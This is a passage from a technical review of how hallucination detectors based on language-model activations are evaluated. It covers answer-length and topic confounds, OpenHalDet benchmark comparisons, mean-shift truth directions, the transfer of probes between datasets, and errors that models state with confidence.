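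For example, suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and half of each group are true. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the short answers are labelled correctly but every long one is labelled false, two-thirds of the answers labelled false are long, while all those labelled true are short, so length appears to have an AUROC of 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of labelling answers and found that answer length did well with labels based on word overlap or text embeddings, but came last with labels from judge models. The judge models' labels also matched human labels most closely on 450 answers.

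This casts doubt on some earlier results, especially those for EigenScore. INSIDE labelled answers with an embedding-based measure and with ROUGE-L at a cutoff of 0.5. When the reference is a single word, that cutoff rejects any answer of more than three words. EigenScore's AUROCs of about 0.8 are therefore probably too high, especially on the datasets with longer answers, though nobody has relabelled the answers from INSIDE. HIDE has the same problem, since its score may depend mostly on the number of keywords. Local intrinsic dimension is less exposed, because its result on TriviaQA held up when a judge model labelled the answers. The FAVA-Annotation results for the hidden score and D-Score use human labels, but true and false passages may still differ in length even if those labels are accurate.

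### Length as a detector

Models often write more when they are wrong, so length can predict errors even when the labels are accurate. With the judge's labels in *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore averaged 0.686 on Llama and 0.656 on Mistral over three datasets. The average length of the sampled answers did almost as well, at 0.680 and 0.645. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may add little information beyond answer length. Semantic entropy correlated less with length and scored higher, at 0.760 and 0.712.

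Length may do well partly because the judge labels refusals as hallucinations, and a sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is longer than a name. When the prompt included five examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions in Natural Questions. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 11 TriviaQA questions in the same setting and length still reached 0.729.

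Some test sets have a length difference built in. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, which comes with prewritten true and false answers. It scored 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical set, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. To remove its influence, they compute AUROC in three steps:

1. Sort the answers into groups of similar length.
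2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and keep only the part of the score that the line doesn't explain.
3. Compute the AUROC within each group and average the results, giving more weight to groups with more pairs of true and false answers.

Correcting for answer length reduced AUROC by up to 0.28, and by about 0.09 for features based on activations, including the hidden score. These features still reached 0.62 to 0.72 in the settings where they were the best method or tied for best, which is good evidence that activations carry some information beyond length. The comparison covers only small models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and Dahlem and colleagues used labels to choose the orientation in each test. On HaluEval, almost all the shortest answers are true and almost all the longest are false, so the corrected result depends mainly on answers of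 medium length.

A feature that seems to measure something else can also be a proxy for length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500 problems. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but removing the effect of length lowered this to 0.474. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models.

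### Subject and type of question

In the pooled test of Yeats and colleagues, score differences between subjects could only make detection harder, because each subject had as many false answers as true ones. In ordinary test sets, models make more errors on some subjects than others, so the same differences can make detection easier. Suppose a model gets 80% of history questions wrong but 20% of science questions, and a score depends only on the subject and is higher for history. With equal numbers of history and science questions, the AUROC is 0.80, although the score doesn't separate true history answers from false ones.

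Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well hallucination can be predicted from the question alone. They encoded each question with a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations or answers, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

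The highest figure was for ParaRel, a set of factual questions whose error rates varied widely by domain. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe trained on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The question's type can matter too, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Seo and colleagues studied trained classifiers, which can learn these patterns directly. A label-free score can't, but it can still benefit from them if its value happens to vary with the question's subject or type.

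### Genre and style

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a text's intrinsic dimension high or low. They treated a single text's token activations as a cloud of points, connected them with the shortest possible network of links, and measured how the network's total length grows with the number of tokens. In *d* dimensions, this length grows as the number of tokens to the power (d − 1)/d, so doubling the tokens multiplies it by 1.41 in two dimensions and by 1.87 in ten.

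Genre strongly affected the dimension. With activations from Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, forum posts and fiction. The order was nearly the same with two other models. The dimension was higher for texts with a more varied vocabulary and lower for texts that repeated words from sentence to sentence.

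Pedashenko and colleagues tested whether style itself changes the dimension by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 40 texts in 11 styles. The originals averaged 8.0, compared with 9.6 for versions with personal details and concrete characters and 9.0 for versions with an uncertain, introspective tone. All four styles that the team expected to raise the dimension did, but only one of the seven more formal styles clearly lowered it, and two raised it. Spelling can affect the dimension as much as genre does. When the team shuffled the letters inside each word of a set of texts, the typical dimension rose from 8.7 to 11.2.

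If a high dimension counts as a warning sign, a true personal story could look more suspicious than a false scientific abstract, and a correct answer could score worse because it includes some hedging. This problem applies only indirectly to Yin and colleagues' score, which compares one activation from each answer with activations from other answers. Pedashenko and colleagues also excluded texts of fewer than 150 tokens because the estimates were unstable, and most answers to trivia questions are much shorter than that. Still, a detector that uses the dimension of a single text would need separate thresholds for different genres, and probably for different styles within them.

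### Controls for a convincing test

Length is the easiest property to control. Researchers can compare true and false answers of similar length and report how well token count alone predicts falsehood. These checks matter especially for the D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues, which cannot exceed the number of tokens.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) scores answers by the model's confidence in the first token. Its quicker check measures the correlation between score and answer length after controlling for correctness. For Llama, this control reduced the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA, where length still had some influence. A score that mostly tracks length may be useful in practice if a model gives longer answers when it is wrong, but counting tokens would work as well and doesn't require access to activations.

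Researchers can control for topic by computing the AUROC within each subject and averaging the results. As a baseline, they can also report the accuracy of a classifier that is given only the question.

Matching format means giving true and false answers the same template, style and kind of ending. People, or a judge model that people have checked, should label the answers, so that a correct answer isn't labelled false because it is a full sentence. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also recommends comparing each detector with linear probes and with simple classifiers based on surface features, and tuning it on one dataset and testing it on another.

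Difficulty is harder to match, because a hard question may lead to longer and more varied text even when the answer is right. The most direct solution is to sample many answers to each question and compare the true ones with the false ones, as Ricco and colleagues did. This also holds the topic constant, but it excludes questions that the model always gets wrong, so it can't test whether a score detects errors the model makes every time. Researchers can keep those questions by using prewritten pairs of true and false answers, but then the model hasn't made the errors itself.

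## Accuracy on other tasks and models

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own scores, each using different models, questions and labels. OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison by running 16 detectors on the same answers. Its 17 datasets cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, science, computer code, calls to software tools and multilingual reading. Most of the answers come from four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, and the team excluded refusals so that long ones wouldn't make length look like a sign of falsehood.

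### One protocol for 16 detectors

Only EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope are label-free detectors that compute scores from activations. The benchmark leaves out local intrinsic dimension, norms and single-answer scores such as the hidden score. It also lists MIND as unsupervised, but Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers, so its high results are not evidence for label-free detection.

The table compares the three scores with perplexity, self-evaluation (asking the model whether its own answer is right) and SAPLMA, a supervised probe trained and tested on answers from the same dataset.

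| AUROC | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-14B | All 17 datasets, Llama-3.1-8B | All 17 datasets, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.598 | 0.721 | 0.820 | 0.623 | 0.613 |
| CCS | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.690 | 0.718 | 0.574 | 0.604 |
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.566 | 0.639 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.579 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.672 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.732 | 0.685 |
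| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.697 | 0.706 |
| Supervised probe | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.733 |

Averaged over all the datasets, perplexity beat the three geometric scores on each of the four models, although its lead over EigenScore on Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.013. A smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets gave the same order, with averages of 0.63 for EigenScore, 0.72 for perplexity and 0.76 for the probe. Perplexity is also much faster, taking 4.5 seconds to score 100 answers, compared with 434 seconds for EigenScore, which needs five extra answers to each question.

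EigenScore may be capable of better results than the benchmark shows. The benchmark uses the last layer, although Chen and colleagues found that middle layers worked much better, and it samples at a temperature of 1.0, twice the original setting. But the samples contained useful information, since SelfCheckGPT, which compares the main answer's text with that of the same five samples, reached 0.729 on questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

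HaloScope's published scores for the two smaller Llama models are identical on 9 of the 17 datasets. This is very unlikely for models that gave different answers, so some of the scores are probably copying errors. Its scores on the Qwen models don't show this pattern and are no better.

### Where the exceptions come from

EigenScore's 0.820 on mathematics with Qwen3-14B is the average of 0.677 on GSM8K, where perplexity scored 0.737, and 0.963 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The SVAMP score is based on very few mistakes. Of the 17 scores published for this model and dataset, 16 are multiples of 1/675, which is what a test with 5 wrong and 135 correct answers would produce. EigenScore would then have ranked 650 of the 675 pairs of wrong and correct answers correctly, but five mistakes are too few to tell how well it would rank others. Comparing the wording of the sampled answers scored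 slightly higher on SVAMP, at 0.984.

The results on code are stronger evidence for EigenScore. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average of 0.721 was the highest of any method, including the supervised ones. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it scored 0.747 with that model and 0.778 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.597 and 0.561 for perplexity. A correct program can be written in many ways, and perplexity may penalise the unusual ones. However, EigenScore scored only 0.526 and 0.531 on the same tasks with the two Qwen models, so its advantage does not reliably carry over to other models.

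CCS also has one striking result, 0.828 on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B. All the scores in that column are consistent with a test that compared only 64 pairs of a false and a true answer, the number that eight false and eight true answers would produce.

### Orientation chosen on the test answers

The benchmark's main results include 1,156 combinations of method, model and dataset, none with an AUROC below 0.5. This would be surprising if Li and colleagues had decided in advance whether a high score means falsehood, because a useless score should fall below 0.5 about half the time, and in other studies several useful scores have pointed in the opposite direction from the one expected.

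The appendices give the likely reason. Li and colleagues apply one orientation rule to every method, and they explain in describing their confidence intervals that it sets the direction on the full test set. They don't state the rule, but the simplest one that fits the results is to report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. Applying that rule requires the test labels.

Under such a rule, a score that ranks answers the wrong way, with an AUROC of 0.40, is reported as 0.60. Even random scores therefore look mildly informative, particularly on small test sets. A random score would average about 0.60 on a test with 5 wrong and 135 correct answers, and about 0.54 with 77 of each, which is close to the size of the TruthfulQA test.

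The label-free rows therefore show how well each score separates true from false for someone who already knows whether a high score means true or false. A user without labels would sometimes get this wrong, and so could do no better than these figures. CCS and HaloScope also had extra help from the training labels. Perplexity benefits from the same rule, but its direction is much less in doubt because improbable answers are more likely to be wrong. The true gap between perplexity and the geometric scores is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

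### Why the largest variance can miss truth

These results may be weak because truth accounts for very little of the variation in activations. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied prewritten true and false texts from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, using three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset, they calculated the average activation of the true texts and of the false texts. The mean-shift direction runs from one average to the other. It accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, but a text's position along it separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.834.

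A two-dimensional example shows how a method can miss such a direction. Suppose each answer is a dot on a sheet of paper. The dot's horizontal position depends on the answer's subject and has a standard deviation of 10. Its height depends slightly on whether the answer is true. True answers have an average height of 1 and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1.33 within each group. The two groups form long, flat clouds that overlap so much that they look like one, and height accounts for 2.7% of the total variance.

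Someone with labels can compute the average positions of the true and false answers, see that they differ only in height, and rank the answers by height, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The direction in which the dots spread most, the obvious choice without labels, is horizontal, and true and false answers are evenly mixed along it. A clustering algorithm would probably split the cloud into left and right halves. Distance from the centre, as in HaloScope, doesn't help either, because both groups are equally far from the centre.

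Contrast pairs avoid much of this problem, because subtracting two texts about the same question removes most of the horizontal spread. Cho and colleagues tested CCS on TruthfulQA and found that it reached 0.85 on Mistral-7B, not far below their supervised probe at 0.92, but only 0.54 on GPT-2. Lee and colleagues measured an average of only 0.564 on the same dataset across three models, including a version of Mistral-7B. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

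### How much the mean shift explains

When Lee and colleagues removed the mean-shift direction from the activations, the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.928 to 0.499. This would happen with almost any data, because the removal gives true and false texts the same average activation, and a linear probe can then no longer separate them. The drop therefore doesn't show that one direction carries the whole signal. Cho and colleagues found the same drop to chance in five models, and they point out that removing one direction is enough to cause it whether the underlying mechanism uses one dimension or eight.

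Used alone, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.834, well short of the 0.952 that a carefully regularised probe reached with all dimensions. Other directions can help even if they contain no information about truth on their own. Suppose one entry of the activation is truth plus noise and another is the same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first entry, but subtracting the second entry from the first gives a much cleaner signal. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for such correlations, reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

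Lee and colleagues also compared ways of reducing TruthfulQA activations to fewer directions before training a classifier with labels. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.795 with the five directions of largest variance, 0.925 with the 100 directions of largest variance, and 0.926 with five directions chosen using labels. The information about truth is therefore spread across many of the high-variance directions, and labels allow a classifier to combine it.

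Label-free methods did poorly on the same texts. These are averages over the three models:

| AUROC | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogues | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.559 | 0.594 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| CCS | 0.564 | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.537 |
| HaloScope | 0.576 | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Perplexity | 0.594 | 0.445 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
| Asking the model whether the text is true | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
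| Supervised probe, best layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Some of these scores are low because of how the test was designed. EigenScore gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't distinguish a prewritten true answer from a false one. Perplexity also does far worse here than in OpenHalDet, where the models wrote the answers themselves. LLM-Check, the method that includes the hidden score, got exactly 0.500 on every dataset. This probably isn't a fair test, because the team had stored only the last token's activation and the hidden score needs every token's. Cho and colleagues computed the hidden score over whole texts, using GPT-2 Large and TruthfulQA. It reached only 0.53 at the best of eight layers, whereas a simple comparison with the average activations for true and false texts scored 0.79.

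The largest limitation of the mean-shift analysis is that it relies on prewritten text. Lee and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA direction on 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 370 of them false, and got an AUROC of 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe on prewritten pairs. The true-to-false direction in the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the one in the prewritten texts. Generated answers may also have a mean shift, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the same shift.

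The effect of model size also differs between prewritten texts and generated answers. On prewritten TruthfulQA texts, a supervised probe's AUROC rose from 0.865 for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. On the generated answers in OpenHalDet, the supervised probe's average on seven datasets fell from 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.76 for Llama-3.3-70B, and EigenScore's fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Larger models may represent truth more clearly, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to detect.

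### Truth directions differ between datasets

Supervised probes look much stronger in these comparisons partly because they are trained and tested on the same task. To measure how well probes work on unfamiliar tasks, Cho and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. They then trained new probes on three datasets together and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training.

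| AUROC | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on the other tasks | Probe trained on three datasets, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was nearly useless elsewhere, and on Mistral-7B it was worse than guessing. It scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The activations clearly differed between true and false texts in HaluEval, but not in the way the TruthfulQA probe had learned.

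Lee and colleagues compared the mean-shift directions from different datasets. The cosine of the angle between them averaged about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. They infer that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves also share a format and a style of false answer, so the directions may partly reflect how each dataset was written. Retraining with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset brought the average AUROC to only 0.703 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

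A small cosine between two probes' weights is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because it doesn't account for how much each activation entry varies. Suppose activations have two entries, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The cosine between these weights is −0.92, but the probes give nearly identical scores because the second entry hardly varies and both probes depend almost entirely on the first.

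Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

(w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes. This equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data, and it is 0.995 in the example. In their experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can't tell a user in advance whether a probe will transfer, though, because w_B comes from a probe trained with labels on the new task.

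Ying and colleagues also report more encouraging results on transfer. Probes trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. Transfer to some kinds of lying failed, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. They conclude that models have both general and task-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one task learns a mixture of the two. When they removed four general directions, probes trained on a single kind of statement remained accurate on that kind, but their accuracy on the others fell towards chance.

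If labels from one dataset are not enough to identify the general direction, a label-free method is even less likely to find it from one dataset's unlabelled examples. A score computed by a fixed formula, such as local intrinsic dimension, has no learned direction to transfer, but its threshold may still need resetting for each task.

### When a label-free score is the better choice

Anyone who can read a model's activations can also read its token probabilities, so a geometric score is worth using only if it improves on perplexity or on asking the model, neither of which needs labels. In OpenHalDet, geometric scores usually did not improve on them. The case for geometry is strongest on tasks where there is a specific reason to expect a signal, such as answering questions about a supplied passage. On CoQA, the label-free version of topological divergence clearly beat a measure based on token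 probabilities with Llama-2-7B, but only narrowly with Mistral-7B. Code may be another such task for some models.

A label-free score can also be safer than a probe trained on other data. Without labels for a new task, a user can't tell whether an existing probe will reach 0.66, as on Qwen2-7B, or 0.39, as on Mistral-7B. A probe trained on several varied datasets is much more likely to work well, at least for instruction-tuned models like those in the table.

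The advantage of doing without labels shrinks quickly once a few are available. Cho and colleagues scored GPT-2's activations by their distances from the average activations for true and false answers. The AUROC was 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25, and 0.76 with 100. These answers were prewritten, and generated answers may need more labels. Still, a careful user of a label-free score would want to label a few dozen answers to check its orientation and set a threshold, and those answers could train a simple probe instead. The remaining uses for label-free scores are tasks that change faster than people can label them and questions whose answers nobody can check, though in the second case nobody can check the score's orientation either.

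## Errors stated with confidence

AUROC pools all the errors in a test set, whether the model was uncertain or confident when it made them. A score that measures only uncertainty can therefore achieve a fairly high AUROC by detecting the uncertain errors, even if it misses the confident ones. To tell whether a score detects falsehood or only uncertainty, researchers need to test it on errors that the model makes with high confidence.

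### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Adi Simhi and her co-authors collected such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and its successor *HACK*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask a trivia question six times, once taking the most likely token at each step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six replies match the reference exactly.
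2. Put different text before the question, ask again, and keep the cases where the answer is now wrong.
3. Measure the model's certainty in each wrong answer, and keep those above a threshold.

The first step separates almost all the questions into two groups. Llama-3.1-8B gave six correct replies to 66% of TriviaQA questions and no correct replies to 31%. It gave between one and five correct replies to the remaining 3%.

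The change of prompt in the second step is mild. In one version, a childlike user asks for help with a school project. Another casts the model as Bob, a weaker student who needs only a pass mark, and includes a few spelling mistakes. *HACK* adds prompts that imitate ordinary use and prompts that ask for accuracy. Even with the prompts that ask for accuracy, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they knew and 8% to 12% of the Natural Questions items they knew. After one such prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. However, the new prompts contain one worked example instead of the original three, which may explain some of the errors.

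To check that the models still contained the knowledge, *HACK* tried to correct the errors by steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it answers. The vector was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had answered correctly elsewhere, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most errors in the first group uncorrected.

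### How many of these errors are certain?

Both papers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they choose the threshold that best separates equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions fell on the certain side. These are the shares for Mistral-7B:

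| Certainty measure | Base model, TriviaQA | Base model, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 18% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Lead over the second token | 18% | 42% | 22% | 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

Instruction tuning also raised the model's certainty in its errors. The first-token probability was at least 0.5 for about 20% of the base model's errors and at least 0.9 for about 20% of the tuned model's.

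These shares don't show that errors made with certainty are a separate kind of error, because any imperfect measure leaves some errors on the wrong side of its threshold. If certainty follows one bell curve for correct answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, and has an AUROC of 0.76, the best threshold leaves 31% of errors on the certain side.

Whether the same errors recur under different prompts is better evidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measures the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of questions with a high-certainty error under both by the number with one under either. On TriviaQA, the overlap for Mistral-7B was 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors, but the least certain errors overlapped almost as much, at 23%. In the instruction-tuned version, the overlap was 36% for high-certainty errors and 14% for the least certain, so high-certainty errors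 look more like a distinct group in tuned models.

Some answers labelled as confident errors are correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples of highly certain errors. One is "species richness" as the term for the number of species in an area, which is right, although the reference answer is "biodiversity". Another is Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a role she played in the 2018 series. Models tend to be certain when they are right, so correct answers mislabelled as errors will be concentrated among the confident errors. A manual check for *HACK* found only one mislabelled answer among 40 labelled as errors, but it didn't focus on high-certainty ones.

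### Detectors on the certain errors

*HACK* also measures what share of the errors a model makes with certainty each method prevents. Prompts meant to make the model more careful did worst, methods based on certainty did somewhat better, and linear probes on the activations did best. A probe trained on a set in which 65% of the examples were such errors beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%.

The certainty-based methods were almost bound to do badly, because the group contains only high-certainty errors. The probes' success is more informative, since it suggests that activations contain information about these errors that the usual certainty measures miss. But the probes learned from labels, and neither paper tests a label-free geometric score on the same errors. EigenScore would probably do badly on the errors with low semantic entropy, as it does on other errors that a model repeats across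 samples.

### Illusions, confabulations and admitted doubt

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by what happens when they ask again. They tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they repeated it with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. They then gave the error one of three labels:

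- **Semantic illusion:** at least one reply is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no reply is correct, but at least one admits doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every reply is wrong and none admits doubt.

The first term comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The third term, "confabulation", is confusing because Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change with the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects.

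Requiring only one correct reply is a weak test for a semantic illusion. In the typical case, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases got a correct answer. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct reply in ten attempts, so the cases classed as semantic illusions probably include lucky guesses. The six-out-of-six rule in *HACK* excludes most of those.

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. The second time, they included an instruction that the model could say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the share of errors with each label and the average share that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

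| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors were run only on answers to the original questions, so inviting the model to express doubt changed the labels but not the answers being judged. When invited, the model expressed doubt about most of the errors that had looked like confabulations. The detectors caught most of these errors but missed half of the remaining confabulations, as one would expect if they measure uncertainty. But these rates are averages over methods whose results differ widely, and the remaining confabulations make up only 4% of the errors.

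Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to say "I don't know" when unsure, the errors that remain will mostly be confident ones, which output-based uncertainty scores are least able to detect. This effect is small so far in their data. Removing the errors with expressed uncertainty raises the overall share of errors that the detectors miss only from 35% to 37%, because semantic illusions far outnumber confabulations.

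Methods that use internal states did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions, while methods based on stated confidence did worst on confabulations. This is encouraging for activation-based detection, but the comparison includes only four internal methods and doesn't separate those trained on labels from the rest.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides errors into "Ghost" errors, which persist across random seeds, and "Flickering" errors, which appear with some seeds but not others. One of its tests uses diffusion language models, which can fill in a text's tokens in any order. The trajectory of the model's confidence before it finalized each token still detected Ghost errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, though Flickering errors were easier to detect.

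### Doubt that doesn't reach the output

Training may make models less likely to express uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A model trained to do well on such tests might represent uncertainty in its activations without expressing it in its answers.

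Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for this kind of hidden doubt. The first version of their paper, from March, compared factual prompts with prompts that invite hallucination and with impossible ones. It put the local intrinsic dimension of the uncertain prompts at two to three times that of the factual ones. The ratios for language models are smaller:

| Local intrinsic dimension | Factual | Inviting hallucination | Impossible | Impossible ÷ factual |
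|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 1.6 |

Only the image generator PixArt-Σ reached the stated range, with 12.5 for paradoxical prompts and 5.0 for coherent ones. Sample size may also have contributed to the differences, since there were 2,000 impossible prompts but only 500 factual ones, and larger samples can raise estimates of dimension. Like Korun's test on GPT-2, this one compares kinds of prompt rather than true and false answers.

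In the March version, Ruscio and Thompson also argue that the signal hardly affects the output. They took the direction from the average factual activation to the average uncertain one and nudged activations slightly along it. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, this changed the output about as much as a nudge in a random direction. But the uncertainty direction can still affect the output. Larger nudges along it in Llama's late layers changed the most likely next token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for a random direction.

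They tried three interventions on these two models:

- A linear probe identified uncertain prompts and forced a refusal. Refusals rose from zero to 100% on Llama and 99.75% on Qwen.
- Adding the uncertainty direction to factual prompts changed the output in 99.75% of cases on Llama and 89% on Qwen.
- Projecting uncertain activations onto the main directions of the factual ones was meant to repair them. Repetitive, looping output rose from 9.9% to 12.9% on Llama and stayed at 1.8% on Qwen.

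The first result shows that a probe trained with labels can recognise these prompts. It doesn't show that the dimension estimate can, or that the model would refuse by itself.

In the October revision, Ruscio and Thompson tested more narrowly whether the correct answer is readable inside the model when the model gets it wrong. They put 500 questions to each of eight models and compared the first token of the correct answer with the first tokens of other answers of the same type. Three ways of reading the middle layers ranked the correct token first in 10% to 16% of the errors. When the researchers raised the final layer's support for that token to the level typical of successful answers, most models chose it in more than half of their failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. This is evidence of knowledge that doesn't determine the output, but the test can't be used to detect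 errors because it requires the correct answer.

### Evidence that the signal is visible or absent

Signs of a model's uncertainty don't always weaken in its later layers. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) computes a score at each layer that is much like weight proximity. The scores for right and wrong predictions already differed several layers before the end, but the difference was clearest at the final layer.

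Unanswerable questions don't always differ geometrically from answerable ones. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) compared each prompt's last-layer activation with the average for answerable prompts of the same kind. Unanswerable mathematics prompts lay farther from their average in all three models tested, but questions about future events or invented entities stayed within the cluster of ordinary factual questions. If models consistently separated impossible prompts from factual ones, these questions should have stood out, though a distance in the last layer could miss a difference in dimension elsewhere in the model.

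Even a reliable signal for unanswerable questions would miss many errors. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates whether a question has an answer from whether the model's answer is right. It cites earlier work in which activations encoded that a question was unanswerable while the model answered overconfidently. Such a signal would not flag "Sydney" as a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", because that question is answerable.

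Ambiguous questions produce another kind of unwarranted confidence. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model may settle on one interpretation and answer consistently, so both token probabilities and agreement among samples suggest certainty. For some models, asking how confident they were worked better than these measures.

### Too much movement or too little

*The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GHOST, a detector that uses different geometric signs for two kinds of hallucination. In "confused" hallucinations, the model's internal reasoning is unstable, while in "stubborn" ones, its activations settle too early as they pass through the layers. GHOST mainly targets confused hallucinations and uses early settling as a complementary signal.

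If the two kinds of error differ from true answers in opposite directions on a score, ranking answers by that score can't detect both. Suppose true answers have a movement score of 5, confused errors 8 and stubborn errors 2. With equal numbers of each kind of error, movement has an AUROC of 0.5, because it ranks every confused error above the true answers and every stubborn one below them. Distance from 5 would separate the errors perfectly, but using it requires knowing that 5 is normal for true answers. Errors that differ in opposite directions might also help explain why movement scores reverse direction between models.

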